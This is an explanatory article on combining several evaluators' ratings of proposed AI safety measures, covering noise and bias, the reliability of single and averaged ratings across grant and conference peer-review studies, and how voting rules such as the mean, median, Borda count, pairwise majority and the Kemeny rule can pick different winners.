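# Combining several evaluators' ratings of proposed AI safety measures

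## What is rated, by whom, and what the combined result is for

Governments and AI companies have more proposed *measures*, or actions meant to reduce harm from AI, than they can carry out at once, and little direct evidence about which ones work. A common approach is to have several knowledgeable *evaluators*, usually people but sometimes AI systems, score the measures and then to combine their scores. The method for combining them is called an *aggregation rule*, and the most familiar one is taking the average. The theory behind these rules comes partly from statistics and partly from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual opinions into a collective decision.

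Suppose a regulator can impose one new requirement on AI developers this year and has a short list of four measures. All four are among the 27 that Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Third-party audits would have outsiders test a model before its release. Incident reporting would require developers to disclose failures, near-misses and security threats. Output filtering would block dangerous material, such as working malware, as a model produces it. Whistleblower protection would let employees raise concerns without retaliation. Five evaluators score each measure's effectiveness from 0 (useless) to 10 (highly effective). The scores below are invented.

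| | Audits | Incident reporting | Output filtering | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Evaluator 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluator 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Evaluator 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Evaluator 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Each score is a *rating*, a position on a fixed scale. A *ranking* keeps only the order, so evaluator 1's ranking is audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, then filtering. A *probability estimate* gives the chance of an event, such as a 2% chance that a certain accident happens within five years. The table contains no probability estimates. Audits have the highest average rating, but three of the five evaluators rate incident reporting above audits, so the regulator's decision depends on the aggregation rule.

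### Noise and bias

All five evaluators answered the same question, but their ratings of audits run from 5 to 9. Olivier Sibony, who wrote *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, defined noise to McKinsey Quarterly as "unwanted variability in professional judgments". He stressed the word "unwanted". Two film critics can disagree without either being wrong, but when two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. In the same interview, Kahneman described bias as the average error.

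If the true value for audits on this scale were 6, the five errors would be +2, 0, +3, −1 and +1, with an average of +1. If a very large panel of similar people would also arrive at 7, the extra point is *bias*, which is error in one direction that more evaluators of the same kind cannot remove. The scatter around 7 is *noise*, and a larger panel would reduce its effect on the average. The table shows the scatter, but a reader who does not know the true value cannot detect the bias. Noise does not show in a single rating. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls it a statistical phenomenon that people can identify only across many judgements of the same kind.

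### A ranking, a choice or an estimate

The regulator may want a ranking of all four measures, so that it can work down the list as time and money allow. Each evaluator then only needs to rank the measures. Adding two points to every score in the table would not change the combined ranking.

Ranking the proposed measures and choosing a single one can require different rules for combining ratings. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treated each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome and asked which common voting rules return the outcome that makes the observed votes most likely. One of these rules was the single transferable vote, which drops the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those votes to the voters' next choices and repeats until one candidate remains. They constructed a pattern of noise for which this rule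 gives the most likely ranking. They also proved that no pattern makes it give the most likely winner, as long as the voters err independently and in the same way. If a candidate is the most likely winner on each of two batches of votes, it must also be the most likely winner on the combined votes, because the likelihoods multiply. The proof shows that the single transferable vote can break this requirement by choosing the same winner for both batches but a different one for the total.

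A regulator choosing several measures must first define success. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022) describes earlier work with two goals. One is to find the set of a given size that is most likely to contain the best option, and the other is to find the set most likely to match the true top of the list. The regulator also needs to know what the measures cost and how they work together, since an audit and a reporting duty may catch the same fault. Scores given to each measure separately don't provide this information, and neither does the taxonomy in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), which lists existing measures but not their effectiveness, cost or interaction effects. Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this gap by asking experts for preferred combinations as well as ratings.

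Estimating risk reduction is the most demanding task for evaluators, because it requires a defined harm, a time span and two numbers, the risk without the measure and the risk with it. A rating of 7 out of 10 includes none of these, and it does not mean that the measure would remove 70% of the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates of the required kind for its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, gained several hypothetical capabilities. Given mitigations that included mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders and safeguards on the models, the experts' forecasts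 fell back close to the baseline, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. The package therefore reduced the forecast annual risk by somewhat under 1.2 percentage points. A regulator can compare a figure like that with the cost of acting. A ranking does not allow this comparison, because one measure comes first even when all four are nearly worthless.

### Two readings of a rating

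Evaluator 3 gives audits a 9 and evaluator 4 gives them a 5. They may be estimating the same fact, the amount of harm that audits would prevent, in which case at least one of them has misjudged it. Or they may want different things. Conitzer and Sandholm draw this contrast for voting in general. Votes may be noisy estimates of a quality that candidates have independently of anyone's preferences, or they may be only preferences, in which case the purpose of voting is to find a compromise. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts that Condorcet developed the first idea in 1785, using a model in which every voter has the same fixed probability of ordering any two options correctly. In *Epistemic Democracy* (2001), List and Goodin describe a long-running debate among political theorists over whether people want political outcomes to be right or to be fair, and add that one can defend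 democracy on either ground or on both.

If the ratings are error-prone estimates of a fact, averaging them partly cancels independent errors, and adding a sixth competent evaluator improves the result. If the ratings express values, averaging has no such errors to cancel. A sixth evaluator is then one more person with a claim to be heard, and choosing the panel means deciding who deserves representation. The average may still be a reasonable settlement, but it has to be justified as fair, and a median or a majority vote might be fairer.

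In practice, one score often combines factual judgments with priorities. For example, two evaluators might agree on every fact about output filtering and expect it to do a lot against weapons misuse (8 out of 10) and little against discrimination (2 out of 10). The evaluator who cares equally about both harms gives it 5. The other puts 90% of the weight on weapons misuse and gives it 7.4. Their average, 6.2, is the score a 70–30 weighting would produce. It is a compromise between their priorities and provides no better information about filtering than either score did.

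Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had experts rate the severity of AI risks over several rounds on one five-point scale that covered deaths, financial loss and damage to institutions. They acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm at the expense of others, and that the thresholds for the different kinds may not be equivalent. Uuk and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking about four kinds of risk separately. It is cleaner to go further and collect factual judgements separately for each harm, where averaging has a rationale, and to settle the weights between harms as an open question of values.

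### Why nobody can check most ratings against the truth

Even for a purely factual rating, the true effect usually can't be measured. The most serious harms are rare or have never occurred, so a period without them is weak evidence that a measure worked. If the biorisk forecasts above are right, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% at the lower risk and about 86% at the higher one. Even if measures cut the risk to a fifth, the ten-year record would very probably be the same as without them.

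Testers can attack a model's safeguards and count how often they get through. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half of the time when they had ten attempts. But the harm that a safeguard prevents also depends on who attacks, what they would do with the output and whether another layer of defence would have stopped them. The report attributes the gaps in real-world evidence partly to the speed of development and deployment, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data.

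Institutional measures such as audits and reporting duties are harder still to assess, because most are new or voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find a lack of evidence on how well mitigations work in practice. They consider it too early to assess in detail how recent legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California will affect risk. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may entrench ineffective measures by acting early or leave society exposed by waiting.

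Expert ratings are attractive to a regulator who lacks evidence of how well measures work, but the same lack of evidence limits what the ratings can establish. Evaluators have to imagine each measure in operation, and they may imagine it working better than it would. Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation of their study the assumption that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. An evaluator who instead imagines a rushed audit by an underfunded agency is rating a different measure with the same name. The regulator also cannot compare aggregation rules by how effective the measures they picked in the past turned out to be, because nobody has a record of this.

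### Four measures and five evaluators

When the list of measures is short, every evaluator can rate every measure. In the table, evaluator 4's scores are one point below evaluator 2's on every measure. The *evaluator offset* is how far one evaluator's scores are, on average, above or below the others' for the same measures. Since evaluator 4 rated all four measures, a low offset lowers all four averages equally and cannot change their order. At academic conferences, each reviewer sees only some of the papers, so offsets can change the order. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) gives the example of a paper that would get 8 out of 10 from a lenient reviewer and 2 from a strict one, so it could be rejected because of which reviewer it was assigned. Evaluators can also compare every pair of measures on a short list, since four measures make only six pairs, whereas 27 make 351.

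The drawback is that twenty ratings are too few to learn much about the evaluators. Evaluator 5 gives filtering a 9 and whistleblower protection a 3, while the other four all rate whistleblower protection above filtering. This could reflect special knowledge, different priorities, a different use of the scale or carelessness, and four scores from one person aren't enough to tell which. Without evaluator 5, the average for filtering drops from 5.6 to 4.75 and the average for whistleblower protection rises from 5.2 to 5.75, which reverses their order. A statistical correction is limited by the same lack of data. It must use the twenty ratings to estimate how high each evaluator scores and how widely each one spreads the scores, which makes ten quantities, as well as the standing of the four measures.

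### Two meanings of "calibration"

Researchers on peer review call evaluators miscalibrated when they use the scale in an unusual way, such as by being especially lenient or harsh. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) defines miscalibration this way, and *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* uses the word in the same sense. In forecasting, calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 20% chance happen. Saeri and colleagues use this second sense when they caution that their panel's probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

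The two properties are independent. A harsh scorer may be an excellent forecaster, and evaluator 4, who has stated no probabilities, is neither well nor badly calibrated in the forecaster's sense. It is therefore clearest to keep *calibration* for the match between probabilities and events, and to call the adjustment of ratings for different uses of the scale *scale correction*. An analyst can attempt scale correction with the ratings alone, because it compares evaluators with one another. Testing calibration requires knowing whether the events in question happened, and for most AI safety measures it is too early to know.

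## How noisy ratings are, and how many evaluators are needed

A common statistical model treats each rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = value of the measure + evaluator offset + remaining error

The value is the part of the score that all evaluators share. The offset is the same for every measure an evaluator rates, and the remaining error is the rest of that evaluator's score for a given measure. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted this model to about 6,000 reviewer scores from NeurIPS 2014, a leading machine-learning conference they had chaired.

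In the invented table, the average of all twenty scores is 6.15 and evaluator 5's average is 6.75, so evaluator 5's estimated offset is +0.6. Output filtering averages 5.6, so the expected score from evaluator 5 is 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2. Evaluator 5 actually gave it a 9, which leaves a remaining error of +2.8. The same calculation for whistleblower protection gives −2.8.

The "value" in this model includes any bias that the evaluators share, so it is not necessarily the true value.

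### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds, and *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) applies them to grant review. *Level noise* is variation in how high evaluators score measures overall. *Pattern noise* comes from an evaluator's individual reaction to a particular measure. For example, someone who has built content filters might always rate filtering highly. *Occasion noise* is variation in the scores the same evaluator would give the same measure on different days.

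The remaining error includes both pattern noise and occasion noise, which one round of ratings can't separate. If evaluator 5 rated filtering again a month later, another 9 would mean the +2.8 was mostly pattern noise, while a 6 would mean it was mostly occasion noise.

The model shows why level noise cannot change the order when everyone rates every measure. The averages for audits and incident reporting contain the same five offsets, which cancel in the difference:

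difference in averages = difference in values + difference in average remaining errors

Offsets still matter if the regulator adopts every measure that scores above a fixed threshold, such as 6. A later section covers how to estimate offsets when evaluators rate different measures.

Offsets, meaning each reviewer's leniency or strictness, were a small part of the noise in both data sets. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the variance of the offsets in the NeurIPS scores was 0.24 and that of the remaining error was 1.27. Hesselberg and colleagues found that removing the offsets would reduce disagreement over grant proposals by only about 1.5%. Most of the noise therefore remains after removing offsets, and a panel can reduce it only by averaging.

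### The reliability of a single rating

The *intraclass correlation*, written r below, is the reliability of a single rating. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the measures:

r = variance of values ÷ (variance of values + variance of noise)

A reliability (r) of 1 means that the scores contain no noise, and 0 means that they are all noise. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) points out that r is also the correlation between two independent reviewers' scores for the same proposals. Suppose the values of the measures have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are then 1 and 4, so r is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2.

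Offsets count as noise if the absolute score matters, but not if everyone rates everything and only the order matters. In the NeurIPS 2014 data, where the variance of values was 1.28, r is 0.46 if offsets are counted as noise and 0.50 if they are not.

Reliability also depends on how much the measures differ in value. If the evaluators stay the same but the values have a standard deviation of only half a point, r falls from 0.2 to 0.06. This is a problem for shortlists, because someone has usually removed the weakest proposals and the rest may be about equally good.

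Ratings can have low reliability even when reviewers agree closely. Of the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the Foundation Dam had the least disagreement between reviewers and the lowest reliability. Its applications received similar scores, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences between applications. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, reports very high agreement among expert reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. That agreement alone does not show that the reviewers could tell better proposals from worse ones.

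### What averaging adds

Averaging the ratings of k evaluators leaves the variance of the values unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by k. Substituting this into the definition of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.2 and three evaluators, this is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or 0.43.

| Evaluators | Reliability of their average when r = 0.2 |
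|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

The first few evaluators add the most. Going from one to five raises reliability by 0.36, while going from 12 to 36 raises it by 0.15. If the values had a standard deviation of half a point, as in the earlier example, it would take 12 evaluators to match the reliability of 0.43 that three reach here.

The formula assumes that evaluators' errors are independent and that additional evaluators are as good as the first ones. Evaluators who have read the same reports may make the same mistakes, which a later section discusses. A highly reliable average can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that selected papers by the number of references would agree without being correct.

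### Reviewers of grant proposals

Much of the research on reliability comes from grant review, where several scientists score the same proposal. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The study had 43 reviewers evaluate 25 applications and found no agreement in either their scores or their written critiques. The estimated reliability of a single rating was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that the researchers were surprised to find that each reviewer was internally consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

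NIH had funded all 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' study, either at once or after a revision, so none was clearly weak. Erosheva and colleagues showed how much this can matter, using 2,076 NIH applications from across the range of quality. The estimated reliability of a single rating was 0.34 for the full set, but it fell to zero when they kept less than the top-rated 69%. This probably exaggerates the effect, because they selected the top applications using the same scores they used to calculate reliability. They also showed that the usual statistical methods can return an estimate of zero when the true reliability is higher, especially with only two or three reviewers per proposal. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong applications, but weak evidence that they can't tell strong applications from poor ones.

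For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) recruited 412 scientists to review the original versions of 48 NIH proposals. NIH had funded half of these on first submission and the other half only after revision. Each scientist rated three proposals, so each proposal received about 26 ratings. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, the average of three reviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single rating has a reliability of about 0.08.

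Reliability also varied with the question. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because past grants and publications are easy to count. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, for which a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers, or 21 if offsets count as noise. Forscher and colleagues conclude that even moderate consistency probably requires ten or more reviewers. NIH proposals typically get about three, followed by a panel discussion that this study did not include. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* also found that the precision NIH demanded would take substantially more reviewers than the recommended minimum of four per application.

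The study by Hesselberg and colleagues, published in September 2026, is far larger, with 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to the four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, which gave the average scores a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers, which Hesselberg and colleagues consider far more than most funders can manage.

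### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured noise in its final decisions by giving the same papers to two committees. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence randomly selected about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and divided the reviewers into two committees. The committees finished reviewing 166 papers and disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (25.9%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

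Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Two committees reviewed each paper, and neither knew about the other. They disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and would have disagreed on 35.1% if they had accepted the same share at random. Again, about half of the papers accepted by one committee (50.6%) were rejected by the other. The committees disagreed most about the top papers. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists.

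For 2014, Cortes and Lawrence's model gives a reliability of 0.50 for a single reviewer's score, adjusted for offsets. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat these figures as consistent, but each average came from about three reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer implies 0.75 for the average of three, whereas the observed 0.55 implies only about 0.29 for one reviewer. The discrepancy may have arisen because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would make the model count some of their shared error as the quality of the paper. The 2021 committees' first scores had a correlation of 0.575, which implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer.

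The table below compares the studies. The values in the last column come from the Spearman-Brown formula, except for the Norwegian funders, where the researchers did the calculation themselves. The NeurIPS rows assume three reviewers per committee.

| Study | Items rated | Reliability of one rating | Evaluators needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25 funded NIH applications | 0 to 0.14 | 19 or more |
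| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH proposals, all funded in the end | about 0.08 | about 36 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 8 to 14 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | 166 NeurIPS papers, 2014 | about 0.29 | 8 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | 882 NeurIPS papers, 2021 | about 0.31 | 7 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities | 0.34 | 6 |

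The two lowest figures come from the two samples that contained no proposals that permanently failed. Across a fuller range of quality, a single rating has a reliability of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, so the worked example, which uses r = 0.2, is at the pessimistic end of that range.

The target of 0.75 is a convention. Hesselberg and colleagues use it as the threshold for good reliability, while Forscher and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable minimum. Erosheva and colleagues use a scale that counts 0.6 and above as good, so they are satisfied with the 0.61 reliability of three NIH reviewers' combined ratings. The NeurIPS studies set no target for panel size. In a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, adding reviewers made the two committees' choices more alike, but each additional reviewer helped less than the one before. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that accepting a smaller share of papers could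 make the decisions more arbitrary.

### Panels that rate AI safety measures

These figures come from ratings of research proposals and papers, and ratings of AI safety measures could be more or less reliable. A grant reviewer reads a detailed plan, while someone rating audits as a safety measure has to imagine much of the measure, which probably adds noise. But reliability would be higher if the list of measures ranged from useless to excellent.

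A regulator can estimate reliability from the panel's own ratings. In the invented table, the measures' values have an estimated variance of 0.30, and the remaining error has a variance of 2.42. One rating therefore has a reliability of 0.11 for ranking, and the average of all five evaluators has a reliability of 0.38. But an estimate from four measures is very uncertain, and these ratings are also compatible with all four being equally good. A longer list gives a better estimate, provided its measures differ about as much as these four do.

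### Noise or different expertise

Low agreement could also mean that evaluators know different things. A security engineer may rate filtering low because she knows how attackers get around it, while a lawyer may rate whistleblower protection high because he has seen it work. Erosheva and colleagues note that funders may deliberately seek diverse expertise, which can lower reliability but improve decisions.

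Even if evaluators disagree because they know different things, a small panel is still unstable, since five other experts might choose another measure. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a process is unreliable if new reviewers would probably reverse its decision, whatever the source of the disagreement. But the source affects what the regulator should do. Any competent additional evaluator helps if the disagreement is noise, but if it reflects knowledge, the regulator should recruit people who cover the relevant fields and ask the dissenters for their reasons, because one evaluator may have found a serious flaw that barely moves the average.

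Repeated ratings provide the clearest evidence of noise. When an evaluator changes a score without having learned anything new, the change is occasion noise, not expertise. A stable difference between two evaluators could reflect either expertise or a personal quirk. The grant and NeurIPS studies were not designed to separate occasion noise from stable differences, because they did not collect repeated independent ratings from the same reviewer.

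Evaluators' reasons for their scores help to distinguish noise from differences in knowledge. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The survey suggests that such cases were a minority, though people are reluctant to abandon a decision and the chairs who replied may have been unusually diligent.

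Comparing evaluators by background is another way to test whether expertise explains their disagreement. If it does, specialists in the same field should agree with one another more than with specialists in other fields. The available results compare reviewers by how much they know rather than by field. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than ordinary panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found slightly larger score differences between more expert reviewers. These findings count against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from reviewers who know too little. Experts may notice more points on which informed people can differ, and specialists may also receive the most complex proposals.

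Discussion lets evaluators share what they know, so if missing knowledge caused their disagreement, separate panels that discussed the same proposals should move towards the same answer. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, so each panel had settled on its own answer. This suggests that the disagreement was noise, although the proposals were again ones that NIH had funded, so they may have differed little in quality.

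Later outcomes could be a better test of averaged ratings, since an average that pools real knowledge should predict them. For 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations. For the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. But citations are a poor measure of quality, and the accepted papers covered only the top of the range. Most AI safety measures have no comparable record, so a regulator who wants to understand evaluator 5's rating of 9 for filtering has to ask for the reasons, request a second rating later and find out whether other filtering specialists agree.

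## How the combining rule decides which measure wins

Even if there were no noise, and each evaluator would give the same scores on any day, the winner could still depend on the combining rule. The invented table below shows an extreme case, in which five evaluators score four measures, A to D, from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Evaluator 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
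| Evaluator 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Evaluator 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Evaluator 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Each of the four measures wins under at least one common rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 | A |
| Trimmed mean | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Median | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | B |
| Share of ratings at 7 or above | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0% | C |
| Worst rating | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | D |
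| First choices | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Borda count | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | B |
| Pairwise majorities won | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B |

### Rules that use the scores

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The measure with the most total points wins, so strong enthusiasm from a few evaluators can outweigh a mild preference among the rest. Measure A gets 20 of its 36 points from evaluators 1 and 2 and wins, although the other three evaluators all prefer B. Under the mean, a rise from 2 to 4 also counts as much as a rise from 8 to 10.

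A *trimmed mean* leaves out a fixed number of each measure's highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Removing one score at each end raises C from 5.8 to 7.0, because evaluator 1's score of 1 no longer counts. A still wins, because trimming removes only one of its two 10s. Removing two scores at each end would leave only the middle score.

That middle score is the *median*. B wins with a median of 8, and evaluators 1 and 2 could lower their scores for B to 0 without changing that median. The median therefore protects the result against a single mistaken or exaggerated score, but it gives just as little weight to an evaluator who has found a serious flaw. A change in one score can also move the median sharply. If evaluator 3 lowered B's score from 8 to 5, B's median would also fall to 5 and C would win.

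The *share of ratings above a cut-off* is the percentage of evaluators who give a measure at least a certain score. With a cut-off of 7, a 7 counts as much as a 10, and a 6 counts as little as a 0. C wins because four of the five evaluators give it exactly 7. Surveys often use this rule when they report the percentage of experts who "agree", and the result can depend heavily on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Winner |
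|---|---|
| 5 or above | D |
| 6 or above | A and C tie |
| 7 or above | C |
| 8 or above | B |
| 9 or above | A |

Under the *highest worst rating*, the winner is the measure whose lowest score is highest. Here that is D, which every evaluator rates 5. This rule suits a regulator who mainly wants to avoid a measure that some evaluator considers useless or harmful. But it gives each evaluator nearly a veto, and a careless low score has the same effect as a well-founded one. Larger panels make this problem worse, because adding an evaluator can lower a measure's worst rating but never raise it.

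Some rating websites could also use the most common score, or *mode*. Xie and Lui (2018), in *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating*, compared the mode with the mean for online product reviews and found the mode more robust to dishonest reviewers. But the mode needs many ratings. In one of their examples, 71% of honest reviewers would give a product the same score on a five-point scale, yet their formula requires 77 ratings to guarantee an 80% chance of identifying that score. With five evaluators, there may be more than one mode. Measure A, for example, received a 10 from two evaluators and a 6 from two others.

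### Rules that use only the order

The other three rules in the results table need only each evaluator's ranking, which follows from the scores:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | D | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | A | C | D | B |
| Evaluators 3 and 4 | B | C | A | D |
| Evaluator 5 | B | C | D | A |

Counting *first choices* gives B three votes and A two. C gets none, although four evaluators rank it second. If B were unavailable, C would have three first choices and win.

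The *Borda count* gives points for every position. With four measures, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2, a third place 1 and a last place 0. B gets 3 points each from evaluators 3, 4 and 5 and 1 from evaluator 1, for a total of 10. Measures that rank high on most lists do well under this rule, so C's four second places bring it level with A.

*Pairwise majority* compares the measures two at a time. B beats A and D by three evaluators to two, and C by four to one. A measure that beats every other measure is a *Condorcet winner*.

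B wins under all three rules. Evaluators 3, 4 and 5 rank it first, and a measure that more than half of the evaluators rank first always wins on first choices and is always the Condorcet winner. Such a measure can still lose under the Borda count.

The first section's table of audits, incident reporting, output filtering and whistleblower protection is less extreme, but its winner also depends on the rule. Audits win on the mean (7.0 to 6.8) and the Borda count (11 to 10). Incident reporting is the Condorcet winner and has the highest minimum rating. The two measures tie on the median, first choices and the share of ratings at 7 or above. Incident reporting loses on the Borda count because evaluator 3 ranks it last, which gives it three fewer points than a first-place ranking would, but evaluator 3 has only one vote in the head-to-head comparison with audits.

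### How a losing measure can change the winner

Suppose three evaluators rank three new measures in the order X, Y, Z, and two rank them Y, Z, X. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the Borda count is:

- X: 3 × 2 = 6
- Y: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- Z: 2 × 1 = 2

Y wins by 7 to 6. Suppose a lawyer then finds that the regulator has no power to impose Z, which came last. With Z off the list, X wins because three evaluators rank X above Y and two rank Y above X, even though no evaluator has changed their mind about either measure.

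The winner changes because two evaluators rank Z between Y and X. With Z included, those two each give Y two more points than X, a combined lead of four. The other three evaluators each give X one more point than Y, a combined lead of three, so Y finishes one point ahead. Without Z, the first two evaluators' combined lead for Y falls to two, and X finishes one point ahead.

So the choice of measures for the shortlist matters more than it seems to. Someone who wanted Y to win could add a weak proposal that Y's supporters would rank above X and X's supporters would rank last.

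Pairwise majority avoids this problem, because Z has no influence on the comparison between X and Y. But it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose seven evaluators rank audits, incident reporting and filtering as follows:

| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Audits | Incident reporting | Filtering |
| 2 | Incident reporting | Filtering | Audits |
| 2 | Filtering | Audits | Incident reporting |

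Audits beat incident reporting by 5 to 2, incident reporting beats filtering by 5 to 2, and filtering beats audits by 4 to 3. Each evaluator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. His theorem applies to two or more evaluators and three or more measures. It asks for a rule that turns any possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and meets three conditions:

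- If every evaluator ranks one measure above another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two measures depends only on how the evaluators order those two.
- No single evaluator's ranking always determines the group's.

Arrow showed that no rule satisfies all of these requirements. The Borda count violates the second condition, as the example with X, Y and Z shows. Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but does not always give a consistent ranking.

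The theorem shows that no rule can satisfy every condition on all sets of rankings, so the regulator has to decide which failure matters least. A rule can still work on particular sets. In the table with measures A to D, for example, pairwise majority gives the consistent order B, C, A, D. Some rules also violate a condition far more often than others.

Ratings partly avoid the problem, because Arrow's theorem is about rankings and ratings contain more information. Evaluator 1 puts A five points above the next measure, while evaluator 3 puts B only one point above C. A ranking records both gaps as one place. If the ratings stay the same, removing D cannot change the order of the other three means, so the mean satisfies a version of Arrow's second condition.

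However, adding up scores makes sense only if a point means about the same thing to every evaluator, an assumption the next section examines. Evaluators must also rate each measure independently of the others on the list. If someone always gives the best measure a 10 and the worst a 0, a change in the best or worst measure will shift their scores for the rest. The measure with the highest mean can then change, as the winner did under the Borda count.

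Unlike rankings, ratings also show whether the measures are any good. The advantage of rankings is that evaluators cannot call every measure excellent.

### Estimating a true order

If the ratings are error-prone estimates of a fact, the regulator can also judge a combining rule as Conitzer and Sandholm did, by whether it returns the order of measures that makes the evaluators' rankings most likely.

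The *Kemeny rule*, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, takes each possible order of the measures and counts how many times an evaluator ranks a pair the other way round. The order with the fewest disagreements wins. In the circular example above, seven evaluators each compare three pairs, which makes 21 comparisons. Ranking audits first, incident reporting second and filtering third conflicts with 8 of them: 2 on audits against incident reporting, 2 on incident reporting against filtering and 4 on audits against filtering. The next-best orders conflict with 10. The rule therefore resolves the circle by going against the narrowest majority, which favours filtering over audits by 4 to 3.

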